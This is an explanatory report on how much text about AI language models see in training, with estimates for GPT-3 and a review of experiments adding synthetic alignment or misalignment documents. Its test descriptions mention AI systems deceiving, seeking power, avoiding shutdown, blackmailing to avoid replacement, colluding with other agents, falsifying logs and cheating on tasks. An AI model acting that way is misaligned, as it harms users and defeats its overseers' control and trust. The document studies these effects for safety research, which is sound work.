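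The assumed 0.5% for Common Crawl may be too high. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a labelled web corpus, reports that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. AI text could be as common as mathematics, since it includes news and fiction as well as technical writing. But GPT-3's Common Crawl pages date from 2016 to 2019, before most people had used a chatbot. If the share were 0.1%, AI text would make up 0.67% of the text seen in training, and about two-thirds of it would come from WebText2.

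The rise from 0.62% to 0.91% also depends on WebText2 having a larger share of AI text than the rest of the web. If WebText2 had the same 0.5% share as Common Crawl, AI text would be 0.57% of the unique tokens and 0.58% of training, so GPT-3's mixture weights would have barely changed how often the model saw it.

Errors in the published figures matter much less. Rounding in WebText2's weight could change the result by about 0.01 percentage points. The dispute over WebText2's size affects the estimated number of repeats but not the training share.

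### From AI text to AI narratives

To estimate how often the model sees AI narratives, we also have to assume what share of each source's AI text depicts an AI system's behaviour. If that share is a fifth for Common Crawl and WebText2, half for the books and a twentieth for Wikipedia, the model would see about 0.68 billion tokens of AI narrative, or 0.23% of its training tokens.

The books supply 17% of the AI text but 35% of the AI narratives. Doubling their AI share would add 0.24 billion narrative tokens, nearly as many as the 0.26 billion from doubling WebText2's share. The narrative estimate is weaker than the estimate for AI text because it depends more on the books, and outsiders don't know which books GPT-3's developers used.

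### One film and one novel

People often want to know how many times a model saw a particular story. For a single work, the estimate is

expected sightings = Σ (epochs of the source that each surviving copy is in)

A "copy" here is any document that tells the story, even if it doesn't duplicate another document. Suppose the plot of a film about a hostile computer appears in one Wikipedia article, five duplicates of that article on other websites, and two reviews that Reddit users linked to.

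| Where the plot appears | Documents (assumed) | Epochs (published) | Expected sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Mirrors in Common Crawl | 5 | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| Reviews in WebText2 | 2 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Total | 8 | | 11.4 |

The model would see the plot about 11 times, half of them in the two reviews. GPT-3's sampler goes through a whole source before repeating anything, so the model would see the Wikipedia article three or four times, each review two or three times, and each mirror at most once. The total would therefore be between 7 and 15.

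The number of mirrors is the least certain input. Brown and colleagues removed near-copies within and between sources, so a faithful mirror of the Wikipedia article probably wouldn't survive. A page that quotes the article amid much other text might. The total would be 9.2 if no mirrors survived and 18 if twenty did. For a famous film, the estimate probably omits much more than it overcounts, since many other reviews, forum threads and lists of film villains would also describe the plot.

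In newer corpora, the number of copies of a text that survive deduplication can affect exposure more than the number of epochs. The figures in Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) imply that FineWeb holds about four or five copies of the average text, and more of popular pages. An estimate of exposure to a well-known story should therefore count its copies in the finished dataset.

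Suppose that a novel about a robot is only in Books2. Any passage from it then has a 43% chance of appearing in training. GPT-3 reads text in windows of 2,048 tokens, so a 120,000-token novel fills about 59 windows. If the software kept these pieces together, the model saw either nearly all of the novel or none of it. If it shuffled them separately, the model saw about 25 of the 59, with gaps between them.

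The novel still adds more tokens to the model's expected exposure than the film does. It contributes 0.43 × 120,000, or about 52,000 tokens, while the film's 11.4 sightings contribute only about 11,000 if each account of its plot is about 1,000 tokens long. The novel's share is therefore about 4.5 times the film's when measured in tokens, but the film's is about 26 times the novel's when measured in sightings. The number of sightings is more useful for judging whether a model knows a plot, and the number of tokens for judging how much of its training was fiction about AI.

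Few novels that people talk about appear only in Books2. If this one had a Wikipedia article with a plot summary, the model would see the summary 3.4 times on average, about eight times as often as a given passage from the book.

### Measuring the shares on an open corpus

Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the share of text about AI in each of GPT-3's sources, but public corpora can stand in for some of them. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), a post about tools for searching such corpora, describes Dolma, DCLM and FineWeb as "some proxy" for data that leading developers don't release. A researcher could replace the 2% assumed for WebText2 with the share measured in OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText with about 8 million pages.

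For a corpus with known weights, the first step is to draw a sample in proportion to what the model sees. One way is to pick a source according to its mixture weight, and then pick a random token within that source. The fraction of picks that land in AI text estimates its training share. Picking random files would miss the effect of the weights, because it would measure the stored corpus. If GPT-3's corpus were stored in 499 files of a billion tokens each, a random sample of files would give 0.62% on the assumptions above.

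*Polish ModernBERT* (2026), which describes a language model for Polish, estimates each topic's share of the tokens in three parts of its corpus, then averages the three shares, weighted by the size of each part. This gives the topic's share of the whole corpus. The same calculation would estimate exposure if it used mixture weights instead of sizes.

A language model can then label the sampled text as AI narrative, other AI text or neither. For long documents, it's better to label a passage of perhaps 1,000 tokens around the sampled token than the whole document. Otherwise a 120,000-token novel with one chapter about a robot would count either entirely as AI text or not at all.

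Existing labels can help narrow the search. *Essential-Web v1.0* comes with labels in 12 fields for each document in its 24 trillion tokens. Wettig and colleagues released their topic classifier, and *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) reports running it on 5,000 random examples from each of several speech datasets to compare their topics. But their topics are much broader than AI.

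Labels for genre are also less reliable than labels for subject. When Wettig and colleagues had a large model label 10,000 web pages, it was at least 75% confident of the topic for 86% of the pages, but of the format for only 79%. A count of narratives depends on both labels. The Polish classifier was right 78% of the time, and its developers merged its labels into eight broad groups because they considered single labels too approximate. A researcher who wants one narrow topic can't merge labels this way, so checking a sample of them by hand is essential.

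The researcher should report the AI share of documents as well as tokens, because the two can differ widely. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counts 154 billion tokens in 365 million documents for the C4 corpus, or about 421 per document. Suppose a sample has 10,000 documents of that average length, and 50 of them are about AI. If those 50 are also of average length, AI text is 0.5% of both the documents and the tokens. If a 120,000-token novel about AI replaces one of the 50, AI text is still 0.5% of the documents but about 3.2% of the tokens, and the novel accounts for 85% of the AI tokens. A large gap between the two shares usually means a few long documents dominate the estimate.

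Finally, the estimate needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well for rare topics, because it still gives a sensible range when the sample contains few examples or none. If a fraction p of n independent picks are AI text, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

If 91 of 10,000 picks are AI text, the estimated share is 0.91%, with an interval from 0.74% to 1.12%. If 23 of those 91 are narrative, the estimated narrative share is 0.23%, with an interval from 0.15% to 0.34%, so the upper end is more than twice the lower end. Narrowing the first interval to about 0.1 percentage points on either side would take roughly 35,000 picks. A sample of 1,000 picks with no AI text would be compatible with a share of up to 0.38%.

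These intervals cover only random sampling error, not labeling mistakes or differences between the public corpus and the one the developer used.

### Searching for AI phrases

Searching for phrases is much quicker than labelling a sample. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of 5 trillion tokens that can count every exact occurrence of a phrase. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) counts phrases in 45.6 terabytes of text and also retrieves the matching documents. The tools in *What's In My Big Data?* count the documents that mention a phrase, so a story that repeats the phrase fifty times is counted once.

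Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, used infini-gram to count phrases in which AI systems talk about themselves or people report what the systems said. She searched the Pile, which predates ChatGPT, and Dolma v1.7, a newer corpus with about 2.6 trillion tokens. The counts below are measured, and each combines capitalised and lower-case forms.

| Phrase | Count in the Pile | Per billion tokens | Count in Dolma | Per billion tokens |
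|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am an AI" | 95 | 0.25 | 1,795 | 0.69 |
| "the AI responded" | 112 | 0.29 | 732 | 0.28 |
| "asked the chatbot" | 3 | 0.01 | 404 | 0.16 |
| "the chatbot said" | 10 | 0.03 | 177 | 0.07 |
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0 | 742 | 0.28 |

Phrases about chatbots became more common between the two corpora, but "the AI responded" did not. That phrase fits a science fiction story at least as well as a news report, so reports about chatbots may have grown faster than fiction about AI. Someone would have to read the matching documents to check.

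If GPT-3's mix had resembled the Pile, the model would have seen "I am an AI" about 74 times in 300 billion tokens. By the estimate above, it saw 2.7 billion tokens of AI text. Most writing about AI at the time evidently didn't use that phrase, and some of the 95 matches may come from people introducing themselves as "an AI researcher". A phrase count is a poor measure of a topic, but it can show changes between corpora if the phrase means the same thing in both.

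Small choices in a search can change the count a lot. Infini-gram searches for tokens, and *Counting Clues* (2025), which used it to count medical terms, points out that capital letters and leading spaces change the tokens and therefore the counts. The style of apostrophe matters too. Šekrst found "I don't have feelings" 4,114 times in Dolma with one style and 3,197 times with the other. In the Pile, the counts were 762 and 129. A search with only the more common style would find 86% of the matches in the Pile but 56% of those in Dolma.

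Infini-gram also limits combined searches. One "or" search can include at most four terms, so counting a dozen fictional AIs takes at least three searches. An "and" search finds two terms only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other. A search for "robot" and "betrayal" could miss a novel that introduces its robot in the first chapter and mentions the robot's betrayal in the last.

Published counts for named AI characters are harder to find. Tice and colleagues searched their training data for 32 fictional AIs, including HAL 9000, Skynet and GLaDOS, as part of a longer blocklist. They report that the most frequent matches were mostly technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". A character's name would be a better sign of a narrative than a technical term, although many pages that mention Skynet don't tell its story.

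### Errors to look for in other estimates

The most common error is to treat the share of AI text in a crawl as its share in training. In the GPT-3 example, this would give 0.5% instead of 0.91%, even if 0.5% were correct for the filtered pages. A figure from the unfiltered crawl could be much further off, because GPT-3's developers kept only about 1.3% of that text. An estimate that omits mixture weights or filtering probably contains this error.

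A dataset's epoch count is the number of times training covers it, not its share of the training text. GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times and Common Crawl only 0.44 times, but Wikipedia made up 3% of training and Common Crawl 59%. Some people read epochs as weights. Doing so with the five epoch figures would put Wikipedia at 37% and Common Crawl at 5%. The total for AI text would be 1.1% instead of 0.91%, too small a difference for anyone to notice the mistake from the result alone.

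Mixing bytes with tokens can distort both the shares and the number of sightings. For example, the published file size of GPT-3's Common Crawl text is its compressed size. Treating it as uncompressed gives about 140 billion tokens instead of 410 billion. Training would then appear to cover Common Crawl 1.3 times instead of 0.44, and the five mirrors of the film's article would count for 6.3 sightings instead of 2.2.

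Using the wrong size for the Pile would also distort the estimate. Gao and colleagues give its size as 825 GiB, or about 220 billion tokens at four bytes each, but the index that Šekrst searched has 383 billion tokens. Dividing her counts by 220 billion would therefore overstate every rate by nearly three-quarters. Much of the difference comes from the repeats built into the Pile, which the index seems to include. If it does, multiplying a count from the index by a source's epochs would count the repeats twice.

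Token counts for the same text can differ between tools. *What's In My Big Data?* counts 286 billion tokens in the Pile and 1.02 trillion in RedPajama, another public corpus. Infini-gram's totals are about 35% higher, at 383 billion and 1.39 trillion, probably because the two tools split text into tokens differently. A count and the total it is divided by should therefore come from the same tool.

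An estimate based only on pretraining data can also miss text the model sees later in training. Šekrst found "as an AI language model" 742 times in Dolma, which she used as a stand-in for the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3. She found the phrase 1,737 times in the example conversations used to train OLMo 2 after pretraining, although these contain only about 0.65 billion tokens. If the model went through each dataset once, counting only the pretraining data would miss 70% of its exposure to the phrase. The error would usually be much smaller for films and novels, since example conversations rarely retell them.

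Finally, a page that matches a keyword may not contain an AI narrative. Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data, about ten times the AI share estimated for GPT-3. They designed the list to miss as little as possible, so that it would catch all 230 of their labelled examples of AI misalignment or conflict between humans and other intelligent beings while flagging less than 10% of the data. The list includes "transformer", which also appears on pages about power stations, and it flags any page that contains both "robot" and "dangerous", such as a safety manual for factory robots. Anyone who quotes a keyword figure as the share of AI narratives should be able to say how many of the matches they read and how many of those told a story about an AI.

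## Experiments that changed how much AI text a model saw

To find out whether text about AI changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to train models on different amounts of it and keep everything else as similar as possible. Few have done this, because it means training several models from scratch. Tice and colleagues at Geodesic Research trained theirs for about $35,000 each, and most later work responds to their findings.

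### Four versions of one model

All their models have 6.9 billion parameters. Each went through 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One billion of the midtraining tokens were multiple-choice questions, so that the models would know the format of the tests. The four main versions differ in their AI text:

- The unfiltered model saw the AI text that DCLM naturally contains.
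- The filtered model saw almost none. The team removed every document that their blocklist flagged, which was 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and filled the gap with repeats of other documents.
- The misalignment model saw the unfiltered data plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave.
- The alignment model saw the unfiltered data plus the same amount of synthetic text in which AI systems behave well.

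The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training tokens in each case. "Misaligned" here means acting against what an AI's developers or users want, for example by deceiving them, seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

The team tested the models on 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents depict only the situations in the first group, because the team wanted to see whether any effect would carry over to situations that the documents didn't cover.

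| Model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the flagged text cut misaligned choices on the article questions by about a third, and adding alignment documents cut them by four-fifths. Adding misalignment documents had a much weaker effect, raising misaligned choices by 6 percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions.

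The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance variation between training runs. The unfiltered model's pretraining also came from an earlier project. The standard errors of 1 to 2 points reflect only the variation across eight ways of presenting each question. The team cites other work which found that training is surprisingly stable from run to run. That may be enough to support the drop from 45% to 9%, but the rise from 45% to 51% is less certain.

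### Token counts don't predict the effect

The team also trained models that saw the synthetic documents only late in training. In one set, the documents made up 1% of midtraining, or about 500 million tokens. In the other, the team took a model that had finished midtraining and trained it on another billion tokens, half from the synthetic documents and half from the midtraining mix.

The table below compares each change with the unfiltered model on the article questions. The last column shows the change in points divided by the number of tokens added or removed.

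| Change to the training data | Tokens | Change in misaligned choices | Points per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged text removed | about 50 billion | −13.8 | 0.28 |
| Misalignment documents, throughout | 5.5 billion | +6.1 | 1.1 |
| Alignment documents, throughout | 5.5 billion | −35.5 | 6.5 |
| Misalignment documents, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | +22.5 | 45 |
| Alignment documents, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | −38.7 | 77 |
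| Misalignment documents, after midtraining | 0.5 billion | +28.8 | 58 |
| Alignment documents, after midtraining | 0.5 billion | −43.8 | 88 |

The effect of AI text per token varies by a factor of about 300. A model that saw 500 million tokens of misalignment documents in midtraining made far more misaligned choices than one that saw eleven times as many spread over its whole training. Predicting the effect of AI text therefore requires knowing what the text says and when the model sees it, as well as how much there is.

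The figure for the removed text is also misleadingly low, because the blocklist catches much more than AI narratives. A single mention of an AI company is enough to remove a document. The removed midtraining documents include a news report about a public meeting on military AI, and a podcast transcript that is mostly an advert for a networking course but briefly imagines humans at war with another intelligent species. If only a tenth of the removed text were AI narrative (a made-up share), the effect would be 2.8 points per billion narrative tokens, which is between the figures for the misalignment and alignment documents that the models saw throughout training.

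Tice and colleagues accept that the blocklist is crude and say such a list is probably unsuitable for commercial models. Its breadth also makes the result harder to interpret. The flagged documents are mainly about science, software, biology, and military or government topics, so the filtered model saw less text on these subjects too.

Repeating some of the remaining text to replace the flagged text is a smaller concern. The filtered model went through its remaining 453.5 billion pretraining tokens about 1.1 times, and training on text a second time helps nearly as much as training on new text. On seven general tests, the filtered model averaged 0.48 and the unfiltered model averaged 0.49.

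The added documents greatly increased the model's exposure to AI narratives. If these made up 0.23% of the original data, the share estimated for GPT-3 from assumed figures, the unfiltered model would have seen about 1.3 billion tokens of them. The synthetic documents would have raised this to 6.8 billion, more than five times as much. On the same assumptions, GPT-3's mixture weights multiplied its share of AI text by only about 1.45.

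### New documents instead of repeats

The paper calls the models with added documents "upsampled", although the team added new text instead of repeating existing text. The team used several language models to write almost 15 million documents, an average of about 2,800 in each direction for every article question. The token totals suggest that the models given these documents throughout training saw each one about once. For each situation, those models saw roughly 2 million tokens about an AI making the same choice, described in thousands of different ways.

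If a developer doubled the weight of natural AI text instead, the model would see the same pages again, including product news, research papers and stories about both helpful and hostile AIs. We can't infer the effect of that from the experiment, because it changed the content and variety of the AI text as well as the amount.

The synthetic documents are unusually direct. They take the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries, but the instructions for all of them were to explain what the AI did, why, and why it wouldn't take the other action. The alignment documents often describe a tempting misaligned action, which the AI then rejects. In most natural stories about AI, many more of the words are about other characters, scenery and plot.

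The team also tested whether ordinary fiction would work, using two other collections in midtraining, both with filtered data. One contained old stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion (5,219 texts, 881 million tokens). The other contained stories about a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented token (28,872 stories, 346 million tokens). Both reduced misaligned choices much less than the scenario documents did, even though the rewritten stories had more tokens.

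The team suggests that fiction contains less information about AI behaviour per token, or that kindness in an everyday story doesn't easily carry over to a high-stakes decision. They also say the difference may arise mainly because the scenario documents resemble the test questions. If any of these explanations is right, a researcher who counts every token of a robot novel as exposure to AI behaviour will probably overestimate the novel's influence.

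### How much survives post-training

After pretraining and midtraining, developers post-train a model, which means training it to act as an assistant. Tice and colleagues post-trained all their models the same way, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The data included some safety examples, mostly about refusing harmful requests. The results below are for article questions, and the post-trained models had no extra instructions about how to behave.

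| Synthetic documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered data | 45% | 35% |
| None, filtered data | 31% | 31% |
| Misalignment, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misalignment, midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misalignment, after midtraining | 74% | 46% |
| Alignment, throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Alignment, midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Alignment, after midtraining | 1% | 15% |

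Post-training reduced most of the differences but didn't remove them. The filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one fell from 14 points to 4. The gap between the two models that saw synthetic documents after midtraining fell from 73 points to 31. When the team told the models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that saw alignment documents throughout.

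The models with alignment documents got worse in post-training. The team attributes this to the safety examples, which covered people misusing AI rather than AI systems deceiving or seeking power. Exposure throughout training gave the worst of the three results before post-training but the best afterward. It also involved eleven times as much synthetic text, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the timing or the amount made the effect last.

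The model that saw misalignment documents throughout made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered model did. The team thinks early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training, as other researchers have found with toxic text. But this model's misaligned choices had already dropped sharply in the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, even though the share of misalignment documents stayed the same. The team has no clear explanation for that drop.

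Another experiment combined filtering with alignment documents throughout training. The resulting model made misaligned choices 4% of the time before post-training and 16% afterwards, compared with 9% and 13% for a model trained with the alignment documents but no filter. In this setup, removing the natural AI text brought no lasting benefit once the model had plenty of text about well-behaved AIs.

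The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 15% on the same questions without any of these synthetic documents. It was trained on far more data than the Geodesic models and differs from them in many other ways, so the comparison isn't a fair one, but its score shows that developers can get a similar result on this test without deliberately adding text about well-behaved AIs.

Fine-tuning the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations made all of them broadly misaligned, including the one trained on alignment documents. By contrast, further training on Python and multiple-choice questions left the differences between the models mostly unchanged.

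### What the questions measure

Readers of Tice and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong suspected that much of the effect came from the synthetic documents resembling the test questions. A model that has read 2,800 accounts of an AI reporting a security flaw may recognise the right answer when a question describes the same flaw. The team's main response is to point to the textbook questions, where the alignment documents reduced misaligned choices almost as much.

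This shows that the models learned more than answers to particular questions. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, and both sets offer two labelled actions and deal with subjects like deception and power-seeking. A harder test would use a different format, such as a long task that gives the model a chance to cheat and never mentions AI safety. The team says its models weren't capable enough for that.

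The team checked the questions by giving them to GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to choose as a misaligned AI would. So a strong model can identify the intended answers, with a few exceptions. In one question, the action labelled misaligned is for an AI to stay within its assigned role instead of sharing safety information through an unauthorised channel.

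A model's preference for one answer position can also distort its score on multiple-choice tests. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest position preference, which may have pushed its score up towards 50%. The error is probably small, because on most prompts the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. If the unfiltered model picked it 60% of the time, correcting for that would lower its score from 45% to about 43%.

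Another reader of the post guessed that filtering directly makes models more aligned but also has indirect effects that make them less so. The paper gives some support for this, because the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one for undesirable traits such as manipulativeness on a personality test. The team thinks the filtered model had not learned well how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random.

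### OpenAI's test with a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same effect in a more capable model. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the alignment documents and another on 230,000 of the misalignment documents, and left a third unchanged. Each set had about 340 million tokens, compared with 500 million in the earlier midtraining runs, with no other data mixed in.

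All three copies then went through reasoning post-training, first on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents.

The models took three kinds of test. On the multiple-choice questions from the earlier study, the alignment copy did best and the misalignment copy did worst, as expected. The differences between the copies were smaller than in the earlier study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies chose the aligned action much more often than the earlier models had.

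The ranking of the three copies mostly disappeared on seven sets of chat tests, which included real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tend to lead to deceptive answers, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The alignment and misalignment copies scored about the same on five sets. The alignment copy did better on blackmail, and the misalignment copy did better on concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the untreated copy on every set.

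The last tests gave the models tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three copies did about equally well. The alignment copy scored best on two tests, which involved colluding with other AI agents and falsifying logs, and worst on one that involved checking a long document.

OpenAI's results agree with Tice and colleagues' on the questions both used. The results differ on how much this matters, because the effect didn't carry over to more realistic tests. Different post-training could explain this, since the Geodesic models had no reinforcement learning. The smaller amount of text could also explain it, and the researchers say 340 million tokens may not be enough. If the documents were spread evenly over the article questions, the model saw about 127,000 tokens on each situation, compared with about 2 million for the models that saw the documents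 throughout training.

The researchers were surprised that misalignment documents sometimes helped. They suggest that any text about alignment might make the subject more prominent to a model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. This would also fit the Geodesic model that saw misalignment documents throughout and ended up better than the unfiltered one. But it doesn't fit the two Geodesic models that saw them late, as OpenAI's model did, because those two were still about 10 points worse than the unfiltered model after post-training.

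Both kinds of document might also have made the models better at noticing that they were being tested, without changing how they would act outside tests. The researchers didn't check for this, and it would be a problem for any study that trains a model on descriptions of AI safety tests.

### Later work and objections

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models first on synthetic documents that discuss a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values if their documents described different specifications. The researchers also report that the method greatly reduced misaligned behaviour in tasks where a model acts on its own.

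In follow-up work at Geodesic, Young describes training a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents in which AIs are misaligned only in a special mode, which a new token switches on. The aim was to confine any misaligned behaviour of the model's to that mode. Both experiments depend on when and why the AIs in the documents behave as they do, which a count of AI narratives would not measure.

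*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed. It cites one study in which documents about a model's principles improved its behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, with effects that could last through reinforcement learning, and others in which the effects faded or depended on details of the training. It also cites evidence that models learn imperfectly from documents with negations. That could matter for AI narratives, since a story about an AI that refuses to deceive anyone still contains a lot of text about deception.

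Nobody seems to have repeated the full pretraining experiment. According to *Announcing Geodesic Research*, Geodesic itself is moving away from full pretraining runs because midtraining can produce the effect and lets the group use larger models. The post also says that Anthropic's related work, *Teaching Claude Why*, doesn't give enough detail for others to replicate. Most new evidence will therefore probably be about AI text that models see late in training.

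The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks post-training influences a model's alignment much more than pretraining does. This is compatible with the Geodesic results, where identical post-training removed more than half of the largest gap between models. The view would be harder to reconcile with the evidence if a large gap remained after the much longer post-training that leading developers use, but no public experiment has tested this with text added throughout pretraining.

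*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an essay that its author calls speculative, argues that the method could do harm because a very capable model might realise that its developers had planted the flattering documents, and come to distrust them. One reader replies in the comments that the model would have to realise this during pretraining or midtraining, or remember the documents in detail later, and that by then it would have seen many other synthetic documents and have little reason to single these out. Neither side has tested its claim.

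### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have changed the number of epochs or the mixture weight of natural AI text while keeping its content the same. Tice and colleagues compared two amounts of this text, the natural amount and almost none, which is too few to show how the effect changes with the amount. If the natural amount raises misaligned choices by 14 points, doubling it could raise them by another 14, or by almost nothing if the model has already learned what it can from the text. Doubling it could even lower them, as the misalignment documents did after post-training.

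A direct test would start with a labelled and checked set of naturally occurring narratives about AI. Researchers would train models with that set at half, one, two and four times its natural weight, scaling the other text to keep the total length and the proportions of everything else the same. To separate the effect of repetition from that of amount, they would train another model on a random half of the narratives, with each one seen twice as often. This model would see the same total amount of narrative text about AI as the model trained at the natural weight, but half as many different narratives.

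At $35,000 a model, training each of these five versions three times would cost about $525,000. Changing only the midtraining data would cost about a tenth as much, because midtraining was about a tenth of the training. That would be a sensible place to start, since text seen late in training had large effects in the Geodesic models, but it wouldn't show what the same text does when a model sees it early.
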